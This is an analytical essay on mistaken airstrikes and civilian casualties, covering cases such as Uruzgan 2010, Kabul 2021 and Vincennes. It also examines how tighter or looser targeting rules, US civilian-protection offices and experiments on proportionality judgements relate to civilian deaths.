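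At 5:36 the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator did not believe it. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, and told the controller that there were "two possible children" and a possible rifle. An intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages to investigators. The messages did not include the word "possible", though the sergeant maintained that every such report had been tentative.

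Two hours later the pilot passed on a fuller count of 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. Without asking the screeners, the camera operator guessed that they were about twelve years old. The screeners then revised their own count of children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

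CNA says that the ground forces did not know the analysts had reported children. The investigation found that the drone crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The radio record shows, however, that a report of children did reach the controller, but it was weakened at each step until it described a possible teenage fighter. A rule that crews must pass on every sighting of a child might therefore have changed little. The analysts were also wrong, since several women and as many as four children under six were in the vehicles.

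The pilot never told the controller about the screeners' other important observation. At about 6:50 two American jets flew over, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. Soon after seven the screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be moving around the soldiers' flank. The pilot later explained that assuming a flanking move was the "conservative" choice, because it kept American soldiers safe.

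The investigators measured the convoy as about 5.5 kilometres from the soldiers when it was first seen from the aircraft and 15 kilometres away when the missiles struck. Judging by the distance, the commander believed the vehicles could reach him in fifteen to twenty minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots thought they would need about three hours.

Other people had the authority and the information to delay the attack. At the special forces operations centre in Kandahar, a captain three weeks into the post ran the night shift and did not wake any of his superiors. The more experienced captain who relieved him fetched a military lawyer. Shortly after eight, the lawyer looked at the video, saw no hostile act or sign of hostile intent, and advised a show of force instead of a strike. Another unit offered helicopters to stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them, and the centre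 accepted. At about the same time, a colonel at Bagram, further up the chain of command, telephoned Kandahar to press for an attack. He had not consulted a map and thought the convoy was still approaching Khod.

The ground commander knew nothing of the lawyer's advice or of the plan to search the vehicles. To reach him, staff in Kandahar had to text the drone crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. The commander says he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to attack. The day captain says he would have stopped the attack if he had heard. Investigators could not determine whether the commander had told Kandahar, because the message transcripts they received end at 6:50.

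The helicopter crews were also misinformed. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the crews, it described soldiers already under fire. A little before nine, the crews fired missiles at the convoy. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Another American count was 15 or 16 dead, while village elders said 23, including boys aged three and four.

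The investigation blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and poor analysis by the command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. "Human error" is an incomplete description of what went wrong, because the screeners saw that the convoy was leaving and the lawyer saw that it had done nothing hostile. The arrangements for passing on these judgements failed, and the people relaying them left out or softened conflicting information.

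### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a family courtyard in Kabul. According to Airwars, US forces had wrongly identified the target, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, as an Islamic State militant.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Commanders had intelligence that another attack was coming and that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drones followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. He stopped at a place that intelligence had linked to Islamic State, drove colleagues around and loaded containers into the car with apparent care. The people watching concluded that the containers held explosives. Reporters who obtained security-camera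 footage from his office found that he had been filling them with water to take home.

Nobody identified the driver, Ahmadi, although he worked for an American aid organisation with an office in the city. The last check for bystanders also failed, and it would have mattered even if Ahmadi had been a bomber. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the inquiry, found that the video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but said that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one.

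Said blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake, and it held nobody accountable, PBS NewsHour reported.

Watching eight hours of video made the analysts more confident without testing their first assumption, because each stop on Ahmadi's route looked suspicious in light of the one before it. CNA found that drones in Afghanistan had a higher rate of civilian casualty incidents than manned aircraft. Said's inquiry recommended assigning someone in the strike team to challenge the others' conclusions.

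Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose software alerts for when people walk into the target area or when analysts have started to follow the wrong vehicle. They examined the Kabul strike and concluded that such tools might have helped to avert it. An alert could have drawn attention to the child in the courtyard, but it would not have shown that the containers held water.

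### Expecting an attack

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

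After a week of attacks, the soldiers reasonably expected another that day. But the earlier attacks were evidence about the ridge, and showed very little about the people standing on it. The more strongly the soldiers expected an attack, the less they needed to see before they were convinced.

Two American pilots made a similar mistake near Basra in March 2003. They noticed orange on a column of vehicles and knew that coalition vehicles carried orange panels so that aircraft would not attack them, so they asked their controller whether friendly forces were nearby. The controller said no. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they had expected, and attacked. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four. Unlike the drone crew over Uruzgan, these pilots noticed the crucial clue and asked about it, but they dismissed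 it when someone they trusted gave them a wrong answer.

Sometimes the person who releases the weapon has no way to tell that the target is wrong. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The American explanation is that planners used an outdated map and thought the building was a Yugoslav military supply office. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), co-written by Azmat Khan of *The Uncounted*, notes that China and Serbia reject this explanation. If it is correct, the crew hit the building they had been sent to hit, and closer attention from them would probably not have saved the embassy. Press reports also attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to old information.

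### Supervising air defence systems

Air defence crews have worked with automated systems for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them only seconds to react. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 such systems and analysed failures in which they shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The study found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, with little to do most of the time but extremely hard judgements to make at critical moments. Two of the best-known failures had opposite causes.

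On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai. The plane came from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a military code that they associated with F-14 fighters, and then said the plane was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

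The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had made the data fit the attack they expected. Iran has never accepted that the shooting was a mistake. The wrong code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport. The displays also made it harder to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending, because the large screens showed no altitude and a crew member had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. The captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

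In the Patriot case, the machine made the first mistake. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad, and the crew of an American early-warning aircraft had correctly reported them as friendly. A Patriot missile battery near Karbala also tracked the jets but did not connect its tracks with that report. Its software then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot.

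A crew that believed its instruments would have spared flight 655, but trust in the instruments helped to kill the Navy pilot. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would therefore have prevented only one of these disasters. In both cases the correct information was available, but the people in charge did not use it in time. Bode and Watts conclude that operators can exercise real control only if they understand how the system classifies targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and are able to question the system's output.

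The Patriot case also shows that human approval can be little more than a formality. The battery could not fire until a person acted, but the operator's action was to change a setting after the software had chosen the target. CNA suggests that different decisions earlier might have saved the pilot. For example, planners had not set up protected corridors for returning aircraft, and training had not stressed comparing the Patriot's tracks with other sources.

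Operators who expected an attack have shot down airliners since then. In January 2020, on the day Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran first blamed mechanical trouble, but later admitted "human error" and said the plane had turned towards a sensitive military base.

### The pilots who stopped firing

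After the first missiles hit the convoy in Uruzgan, the helicopter crews fired rockets at people on the ground. Then the pilots saw survivors running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually means women. They stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilian casualties. According to The Week, the drone crew also noticed bright clothing at 9:15, when three survivors were waving at the helicopters.

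The pilots' decision probably saved lives. The drone crew had one missile left and had planned to use it on anyone who escaped from the wreckage. The pilots had strong reasons to continue, since they believed the convoy was about to overrun American soldiers they knew, but they changed their minds because of something they saw for themselves.

The helicopter pilots also had advantages that the drone crew lacked. It was daylight by nine, and helicopters fly low and slowly. The ground commander had insisted on helicopters for this reason, and had been furious when jets arrived instead. The best chance of discovering the mistake was a close pass before firing, which might have let the pilots see the women earlier, but the controller had told them to stay out of earshot so as not to alert the convoy.

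CNA uses the Uruzgan attack as evidence that involving a person in the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome. But it is also evidence that the last person in the chain can correct an error that everyone before them passed along.

### Attacks that nobody investigates

Investigation files, like casualty counts, leave out attacks that someone called off. If the Uruzgan pilots had turned back before the first shot, no general would have interviewed dozens of witnesses. The American military carried out thousands of assessments and investigations of civilian casualties in 18 years, according to War on the Rocks, and these have the same gap.

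This makes it impossible to work out from the files how reliable people are. Suppose air crews come across 1,000 groups of civilians who look like fighters, recognise 990 of them as civilians in time, and attack the other ten. Much worse crews might come across only 20 such groups, recognise half, and also attack ten. In each case an investigator would receive ten files, each with a missed clue and an ignored warning, and could not tell a 1 per cent failure rate from one of 50 per cent. Investigations can explain how a check fails, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the times the check worked.

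Warning signs are subject to the same problem. The ignored report of children in Uruzgan stands out because we now know that children were there. To judge how much weight the crew should have given it, we would also need the cases in which screeners reported children and were wrong. The camera operator remembered men who had shown no weapons on video but turned out to be armed. His sample was biased in the opposite direction, because he had learned this from photographs of strikes that had gone ahead. Files on civilian deaths also leave out the harm caused by excessive caution, as when a crew lets a vehicle pass and the fighters in it later kill someone.

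Even among attacks that killed civilians, the detailed evidence comes from only a few. *"Mistakes" in War* analyses more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria. They total about 5,600 pages, or roughly four pages each, compared with more than 2,000 for Uruzgan. Long files tend to follow strikes that killed many people at once or caused a political crisis. The shooting of one driver at a checkpoint is unlikely to lead to a long file, although such shootings made up a large part of the casualties in Afghanistan.

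After the Uruzgan attack, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

Armed forces could collect some of the missing evidence by recording each attack that someone called off and why. The 2010 study team made a start by setting up a shared page where troops could describe "near-incidents" as well as actual ones. The page was on a classified military network, so outside researchers cannot use it to find out how often someone noticed a mistake in time to stop the attack.

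## What happened when commanders tightened or relaxed the rules

Armed forces rarely publish the attacks they call off, but they sometimes change the rules for a whole war at once. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment, meaning one they did not arrange, and compare what happened before and after it. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else that affects civilian deaths changed at the same time, which is almost never true in war.

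### Tighter rules in Afghanistan, 2009

According to the UN mission in Afghanistan, international airstrikes killed 552 civilians in 2008. General Stanley McChrystal took command of the international force in June 2009 and the next month issued a directive allowing airstrikes on houses only under narrow conditions. Troops could still call in aircraft to save their own lives if they had no other option.

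If a patrol took fire from a farm compound before the directive, its leader might have asked for the building to be bombed. The directive required the leader to first consider tactical alternatives, such as pulling back out of range or surrounding the compound and waiting. The fighters might escape, but McChrystal thought killing them was not worth losing public support over civilian deaths.

From 2009, planners also paid more attention to what might put civilians at risk, and intelligence staff recorded patterns of daily life, according to CNA. The aim was to leave fewer decisions to people during a fight. The practice did not reach everyone who needed it. The soldiers who attacked girls cutting grass in Kunar in 2011 lacked this kind of knowledge.

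Deaths from international airstrikes fell to 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, 69 per cent below the 2008 level. Over the same period the number of American troops in the country roughly tripled and the fighting grew heavier, so the fall cannot be explained by less fighting.

McChrystal's rules may not explain the whole drop in deaths from airstrikes. His predecessor had already tightened the rules in September 2008, after an airstrike on the village of Azizabad that killed about 90 civilians by the UN's count. More troops on the ground also meant that more people could look at a target from close by. Some of the harm may also have shifted from airstrikes to shootings, given how many civilians soldiers shot at checkpoints and from convoys in 2010. The figures are good evidence that restricting airstrikes reduced deaths from airstrikes, but weaker evidence that it reduced civilian deaths overall.

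Many soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. CNA found that the measures as a whole reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. But *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan, cites research suggesting that restraint saved Afghan civilians but led to more American casualties. Both claims could be true, because a mission can succeed even if more soldiers die. American losses would probably have risen anyway with three times as many troops, so it is hard to say how much the rules added.

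The attack on the convoy in Uruzgan came seven months after the directive. The ground commander believed that the vehicles threatened his soldiers, and McChrystal had kept an exception for self-defence. No army is likely to give up that exception, but it means the rule restrains commanders least when they wrongly believe their troops are in danger.

### Looser rules in Afghanistan, 2017

For some years before 2017, American aircraft could generally attack the Taliban only when its fighters were close to American or Afghan troops. Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress in October 2017 that the Trump administration had dropped this requirement, so aircraft could attack camps and other targets far from any fighting.

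In *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, a paper from the Costs of War project at Brown University, Crawford (2020) says that relaxing the rules caused a massive increase in civilian casualties, and reports that deaths rose by 330 per cent. The UN's figures for international airstrikes show the same rise, from 127 civilians killed in 2016 to 546 in 2019.

American aircraft were also dropping far more bombs. The table shows the UN's counts beside the US Air Force's totals of weapons released. Some of those totals appear in *US Conducted Record-Setting Bomb Drops Over Afghanistan in 2019* (2020).

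| Year | Rules on airstrikes | Civilians killed by international airstrikes | Weapons released | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | tight | 171 | 5,101 | 34 |
| 2011 | tight | 187 | 5,411 | 35 |
| 2016 | tight | 127 | 1,337 | 95 |
| 2017 | loosened during the year | 154 | 4,361 | 35 |
| 2018 | loose | 393 | 7,362 | 53 |
| 2019 | loose | 546 | 7,423 | 74 |

Between 2016 and 2019, weapons released rose 5.6 times and civilian deaths 4.3 times, so deaths per 1,000 weapons fell from 95 to 74. At the 2016 rate, the weapons released in 2019 would have killed about 705 civilians, more than the actual toll. On these figures, the increase in bombing more than accounts for the increase in deaths.

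Starting from 2017 gives the opposite impression, because over the next two years the number of weapons rose by 70 per cent and deaths per 1,000 weapons doubled. Neither 2016 nor 2017 is a good baseline. The rules changed partway through 2017, and the 2016 rate depends heavily on one operation near the city of Kunduz in November 2016, which killed 33 civilians by the US military's count. Without that operation, the 2016 rate would be about 70 deaths per 1,000 weapons, close to the rate for 2019.

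The two sets of figures also do not quite match. Janes notes that the Air Force totals cover only aircraft under its regional air commander's control, whereas the UN tries to count the victims of every international airstrike. A "weapon" can be a small missile or a very large bomb. The trend reverses if deaths are measured per flight instead of per weapon. Manned aircraft released weapons on 966 flights in 2018 and 2,434 in 2019, so deaths per flight fell by almost half, while deaths per weapon rose by more than a third. The flight figures leave out drones, and the Air Force first reported only 500 such flights for 2018.

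The average number of civilians killed per bomb can also fall when no kind of strike has become safer. Suppose an air force drops 1,000 bombs a year to help troops fighting in villages, and they kill 100 civilians. New rules then allow another 3,000 bombs a year on remote camps, which kill 60 civilians, while looser checks raise the deaths from the 1,000 village bombs to 140. Total deaths have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 to 50 per 1,000 bombs. Something like this may have happened in Afghanistan, because the old rules had largely limited aircraft to urgent strikes, which are the hardest to check.

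Dividing by the number of weapons may remove part of the effect that Crawford wanted to measure. If the new rules made more targets available, they caused some of the extra bombing and the deaths that resulted from it. But the administration also sent more troops and wanted to push the Taliban into negotiations, so it might have bombed more under the old rules too. The effect of Israel's looser limits in October 2023 is hard to isolate for the same reason, since the change coincided with a far heavier bombing campaign. Crawford's figure of 330 per cent is correct for the rise in deaths, but it does not show how many of those deaths the old rules would have prevented.

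The US military's spokesman, Colonel Sonny Leggett, rejected the paper's analysis as "one-sided" and said that it relied on disputed data and ignored the civilians killed by the Taliban and Islamic State (Gul 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*). Those groups did harm many more civilians, but that is irrelevant to whether deaths from American airstrikes rose, or why. The data are disputed, as the gap between the American and UN totals for 2019 shows, but Leggett did not say which figures were wrong.

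Leggett also said that civilian casualties from American airstrikes had "all but ceased" after the United States signed a deal with the Taliban in February 2020. Crawford agrees and attributes the drop to fewer strikes. The Afghan air force, meanwhile, flew more missions. It killed 86 civilians in the first half of 2020 and 70 in the following three months, so the monthly average rose by about 60 per cent. Torek Farhadi, a former adviser to the Afghan government, said that its crews had little skill and often acted on tips that stemmed from tribal rivalries. Leggett defended the care the crews took. Restraint by one air force protects civilians less if a less capable ally takes over the bombing.

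### The "near certainty" standard in Pakistan

The United States also carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was not officially at war and the CIA ran most of them. Under President George W. Bush, officials had to be reasonably certain that a strike would not kill civilians, but in practice they accepted some civilian deaths. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced a stricter standard for places outside recognised war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilians would be killed.

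Of the two "near certainty" conditions, the first addresses misidentification and the second addresses collateral damage, in effect setting the casualty cut-off value at zero. According to Raman and colleagues, the first condition made signature strikes harder to justify, because officials now had to know who the target was and could not rely on behaviour that looked like a terrorist's. Commanders also gave more weight to the collateral damage estimate, and lawyers examined each case more closely.

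The researchers used strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit that compiled press reports and official statements. They took the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimate of civilian deaths in each strike, and added up the deaths by month. They then applied a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at the moment a policy begins. In simplified form, the model is:

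deaths in a month = *a* + *b* × *after* + trend + chance

*After* is 0 before the policy takes effect and 1 from then on. The trend is a line that may slope differently before and after that date. If deaths had already been falling steadily, the two lines would meet at that date and *b* would be zero. A gap between them there is the estimated effect of the policy, provided nothing else changed suddenly at the same time.

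Raman and colleagues set the start of the policy at July 2011 and found that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month and about two per strike. Combatants' share of the dead rose by about 20 percentage points. They found no abrupt change in the number of strikes, the number of combatants killed or the weather, which suggests that the result does not come from a general slowdown in the campaign or an artifact of the method.

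The three researchers date the change to July 2011, 22 months before Obama's speech. In an article for the Modern War Institute, they say officials told them the standard was already in use about two years before the announcement. Their data include 607 civilian deaths before July 2011, 83 between then and the speech, and 7 afterwards. A policy that began in 2011 could therefore have prevented hundreds of deaths, but most of the fall had already happened by the time of the speech in 2013. Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer and critic of the drone programme, concluded that the stricter limits had an effect "only at the margins". The researchers reply that such critics have the wrong date.

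The interviews, however, gave a range of 18 to 30 months before the speech. The researchers chose July 2011 partly by searching statistically for the point at which the casualty figures changed. They then tried every starting month from October 2010 to May 2013 and found the most significant result near July 2011. That does little to confirm the date, because anyone who finds the sharpest drop in a series and then tests for a drop there is likely to find one. The usual significance tests assume that the researcher fixed the date beforehand.

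Even with that advantage, the results are not very firm. The study reports each estimate in three versions. In the most cautious, a drop in monthly deaths at least this large would occur by chance 6.9 per cent of the time. For deaths per strike, the figure is 10 per cent. When the researchers used four years of data on each side of the date instead of roughly a year and a half to two years, the estimated drop shrank to between 8.5 and 9.5 deaths a month and about one death per strike. They also found no sudden change when they analysed strikes individually instead of by month, although average deaths per strike were clearly lower after July 2011.

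A few very deadly strikes can strongly affect data like these. In March 2011 a drone strike on a tribal meeting at Datta Khel killed about 40 people, most of them civilians by many accounts. The method gives the most weight to the months closest to the starting date, so this attack raises the line before that date. Some of the later fall may be a return to normal after an unusually deadly spring. Two deadly operations in July 2012 have the opposite effect. When the researchers left out the period between July 2011 and the speech, the estimated drop grew to about 15 deaths a month.

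Strikes also became less frequent. The study's average fell from 5.2 strikes a month before July 2011 to 3.2 afterwards, while civilian deaths fell from 11.9 a month to 1.7. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 3.2 strikes a month would have killed about 7.3 civilians. So fewer strikes can account for a little under half of the fall in deaths, and fewer deaths per strike for the rest. This is possible even though the number of strikes did not change suddenly, because it could have declined gradually.

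Raman and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many deaths the policy prevented. For each strike after July 2011, it randomly drew the civilian death toll of an earlier strike that the Obama administration had authorised. After 5,000 rounds, the average was 2.8 deaths per strike. The researchers subtracted the deaths that occurred from the simulated total and counted the remaining 320 as averted. This assumes that strikes would have stayed as deadly without the policy. But civilians had made up a larger share of those killed in the Bush years than in Obama's first years, so some improvement was already under way. The 320 is therefore better read as the difference in deaths between two periods than as the number of lives the policy saved.

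Bennett-Jones (2015), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, gives other reasons why strikes in Pakistan became safer. Newer drones could stay in the air longer and carried missiles with smaller warheads. The United States had also spent years and large sums learning who the militants were and where they went. Raman and colleagues reply that better equipment spares civilians only if the rules require people to use it that way. This is plausible, but it means the study cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the technology that made it possible to follow.

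Yemen offers a rough comparison because the same standard applied there, but Bennett-Jones finds no equivalent trend. At least 54 strikes before the speech killed 49 to 56 civilians, and 23 strikes after it killed 7 to 24. That is about one civilian death per strike before the speech and between 0.3 and one after it, so the figures are consistent with a large improvement or none. Bennett-Jones suggests that American intelligence was poorer in Yemen, and that the military's special operations command, which had more control there, may have applied the standard less strictly than the CIA. If the intelligence was poorer, the president's order to be nearly certain would have been harder to follow.

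Deaths in Pakistan did fall, and stricter approval probably contributed. The three researchers also say that protecting civilians in such campaigns involves no trade-off, since no attack on the United States came out of Pakistan afterwards. A few years without an attack is weak evidence for this, because such attacks were rare before the change too.

### Drones and manned aircraft under the same rules

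In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone attacks were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by manned aircraft, according to a 2014 paper by CNA. Both kinds of aircraft were operating under the tightened rules. American officials described drones as surgical, and drones can watch a target for hours without risk to the crew.

CNA argues that planning and training, as well as the aircraft, determine whether an attack harms civilians. It blames weaknesses in planning and training that the military had failed to recognise and correct, rather than the aircraft. Uruzgan fits this explanation, because the drone's camera worked and the errors came from the people who interpreted its pictures and passed on what they saw.

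The ratio compares how likely drone and manned aircraft attacks were to harm any civilians, not how many they harmed. A ratio of ten could come from rates of 0.5 and 5 per cent or from 5 and 50 per cent. Nobody assigned targets to drones and manned aircraft at random, so the drones may have attacked people in more dangerous places. Video may also have captured more of the mistakes in drone attacks, since a drone can stay over the site while a jet has to leave. This would make the drones look worse by comparison. The figures from 2010 and 2011 also do not show how later crews performed.

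CNA found that in Pakistan, both the share of strikes that harmed civilians and the number of casualties per harmful strike had fallen over several years. About 8 per cent of strikes since 2011 still caused civilian casualties, with a sharp drop in 2013. This looks more like gradual improvement than a single change in July 2011. The Pakistan strikes were more likely to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan, although the two campaigns differed in many ways.

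The Afghan comparison is evidence against the idea that a safe distance is enough to stop attackers from killing civilians out of fear. Drone crews were in no danger themselves, but the troops they were protecting were, and the crews over Uruzgan had come to share that sense of danger from thousands of kilometres away.

### Offices for protecting civilians

The United States later tried to make civilian protection a permanent part of its military instead of leaving it to individual commanders. After the mistaken strike in Kabul and press investigations of other attacks, the Pentagon published a plan with 133 actions in August 2022. In 2023 it set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and issued a binding policy for all the armed forces.

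Several of the actions addressed the kinds of error that led to the attacks in Uruzgan and Kabul. Partly to prevent misidentification, the army reopened a school for "red teams", whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals. Engineers were building a database of civilian harm across all commands. It was due to open in October 2025 and would have made it easier to learn from earlier mistakes.

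The plan was behind schedule before the cuts began. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's watchdog, judged that seven of the plan's eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and four partly complete. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble finding and training qualified staff. The committee in charge did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. Just Security notes that many of these findings match what the advocacy group CIVIC had found under the Biden administration.

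In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but cuts went ahead without one. The committee stopped meeting, the army ended its funding for the database and the red-team instructors, and at least one command had given up most of its civilian-protection staff by March 2025. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten to one.

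The centre has also developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are. In an army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent, but this figure does not measure whether the assessments were correct.

Staff officers and commands told the inspector general that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentification wastes munitions. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the criticism may lead to a partial reversal of the cuts. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that reviews were under way but rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

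### Yemen in 2025

The first large American air campaign of Trump's second term began on 15 March 2025 and lasted 53 days. Its targets were the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Four organisations have counted the civilian dead, and their totals are closer than most:

| Source | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
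| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | at least 224 | – |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 |

Mwatana's researchers visited several of the sites and interviewed 59 survivors, witnesses and others, according to Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The Pentagon's figures come from its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. They cover only three strikes, and Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured in a strike near the city of Saada, but its text reverses those numbers. If the text is right, the official total is 132 dead instead of 153.

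The previous American campaign against the Houthis, under President Biden, lasted about a year and killed far fewer civilians. Mwatana counted five civilian deaths, and the Yemen Data Project counted 21. The Pentagon assessed that all American operations worldwide killed two civilians in 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

Heavier bombing does not explain the difference in Yemen, unlike in Afghanistan. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 American strikes in 2025, with about 70 deaths per 100 strikes. It says the earlier campaign involved fewer strikes and puts its death toll at 21. At the 2025 rate, 21 deaths would correspond to just 30 strikes in a year, but American and British forces said they hit more than 60 targets on the first night of the earlier campaign alone.

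Two attacks caused most of the deaths. By the Pentagon's figures, the strike on the fuel port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians, and the strike on a detention centre for African migrants near Saada killed 68. Ras Isa is a dual-use object because it supplied fuel to civilians as well as supplying the Houthis, and people were working there during the strike. Without these two attacks, the 2025 rate would be about 27 deaths per 100 strikes. Much of the increase may therefore come from a decision to attack a kind of target that the earlier campaign had mostly left alone.

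It is hard to say how much the staff cuts contributed to civilian harm in Yemen. The proposals to close the centre were only a month old when the campaign began, and the inspector general's evidence that a command had given up most of its specialists dates from the month the campaign began. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They know the work well, though some of them had helped to build the programme. A fully staffed office might have warned about the workers at Ras Isa, but a commander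 could still have ordered the strike. At most, the Yemen figures support the conclusion that the changes together made American strikes more dangerous for civilians.

Cuts to these offices also make their own effects harder to measure, because the same staff investigate reports of civilian deaths. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions that American forces had used against Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there by July. If official counts fall, it will be hard to tell whether American forces are killing fewer civilians or have fewer staff investigating reports of deaths.

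## What experiments show about human judgement and deference to machines

The effects of changing the rules for strikes are hard to isolate in war, because the same strike never happens again under a different rule or commander. In an experiment, researchers can present the same hypothetical strike to hundreds of people and change a single detail, although the participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Such experiments cover two parts of approving an attack: judging how much civilian harm a target justifies, and whether to believe a machine's identification of the target.

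### How many civilian deaths a target justifies

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts apply the proportionality rule consistently. The researchers presented two hypothetical strikes to 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and about six in ten had combat experience. The full scenarios and tables are in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

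In both scenarios, a country is two weeks into a war against an unjustified invasion. It can bomb either the invader's general headquarters, which would considerably damage the invader's ability to run the war, or a fairly small air base, one of three the invader uses. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, and the opportunity will probably be gone the next day. The researchers specified that no less harmful method would achieve the same result.

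Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if no civilian died, allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, state a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The law excludes the first two answers when the target has real military value. Academics and officers mostly avoided those two, while the public's answers were spread fairly evenly between them and a stated maximum. The academics and officers therefore seemed to understand the general rule, but they disagreed widely about how many deaths to allow.

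| Group | Headquarters: median limit on deaths | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median limit on deaths | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

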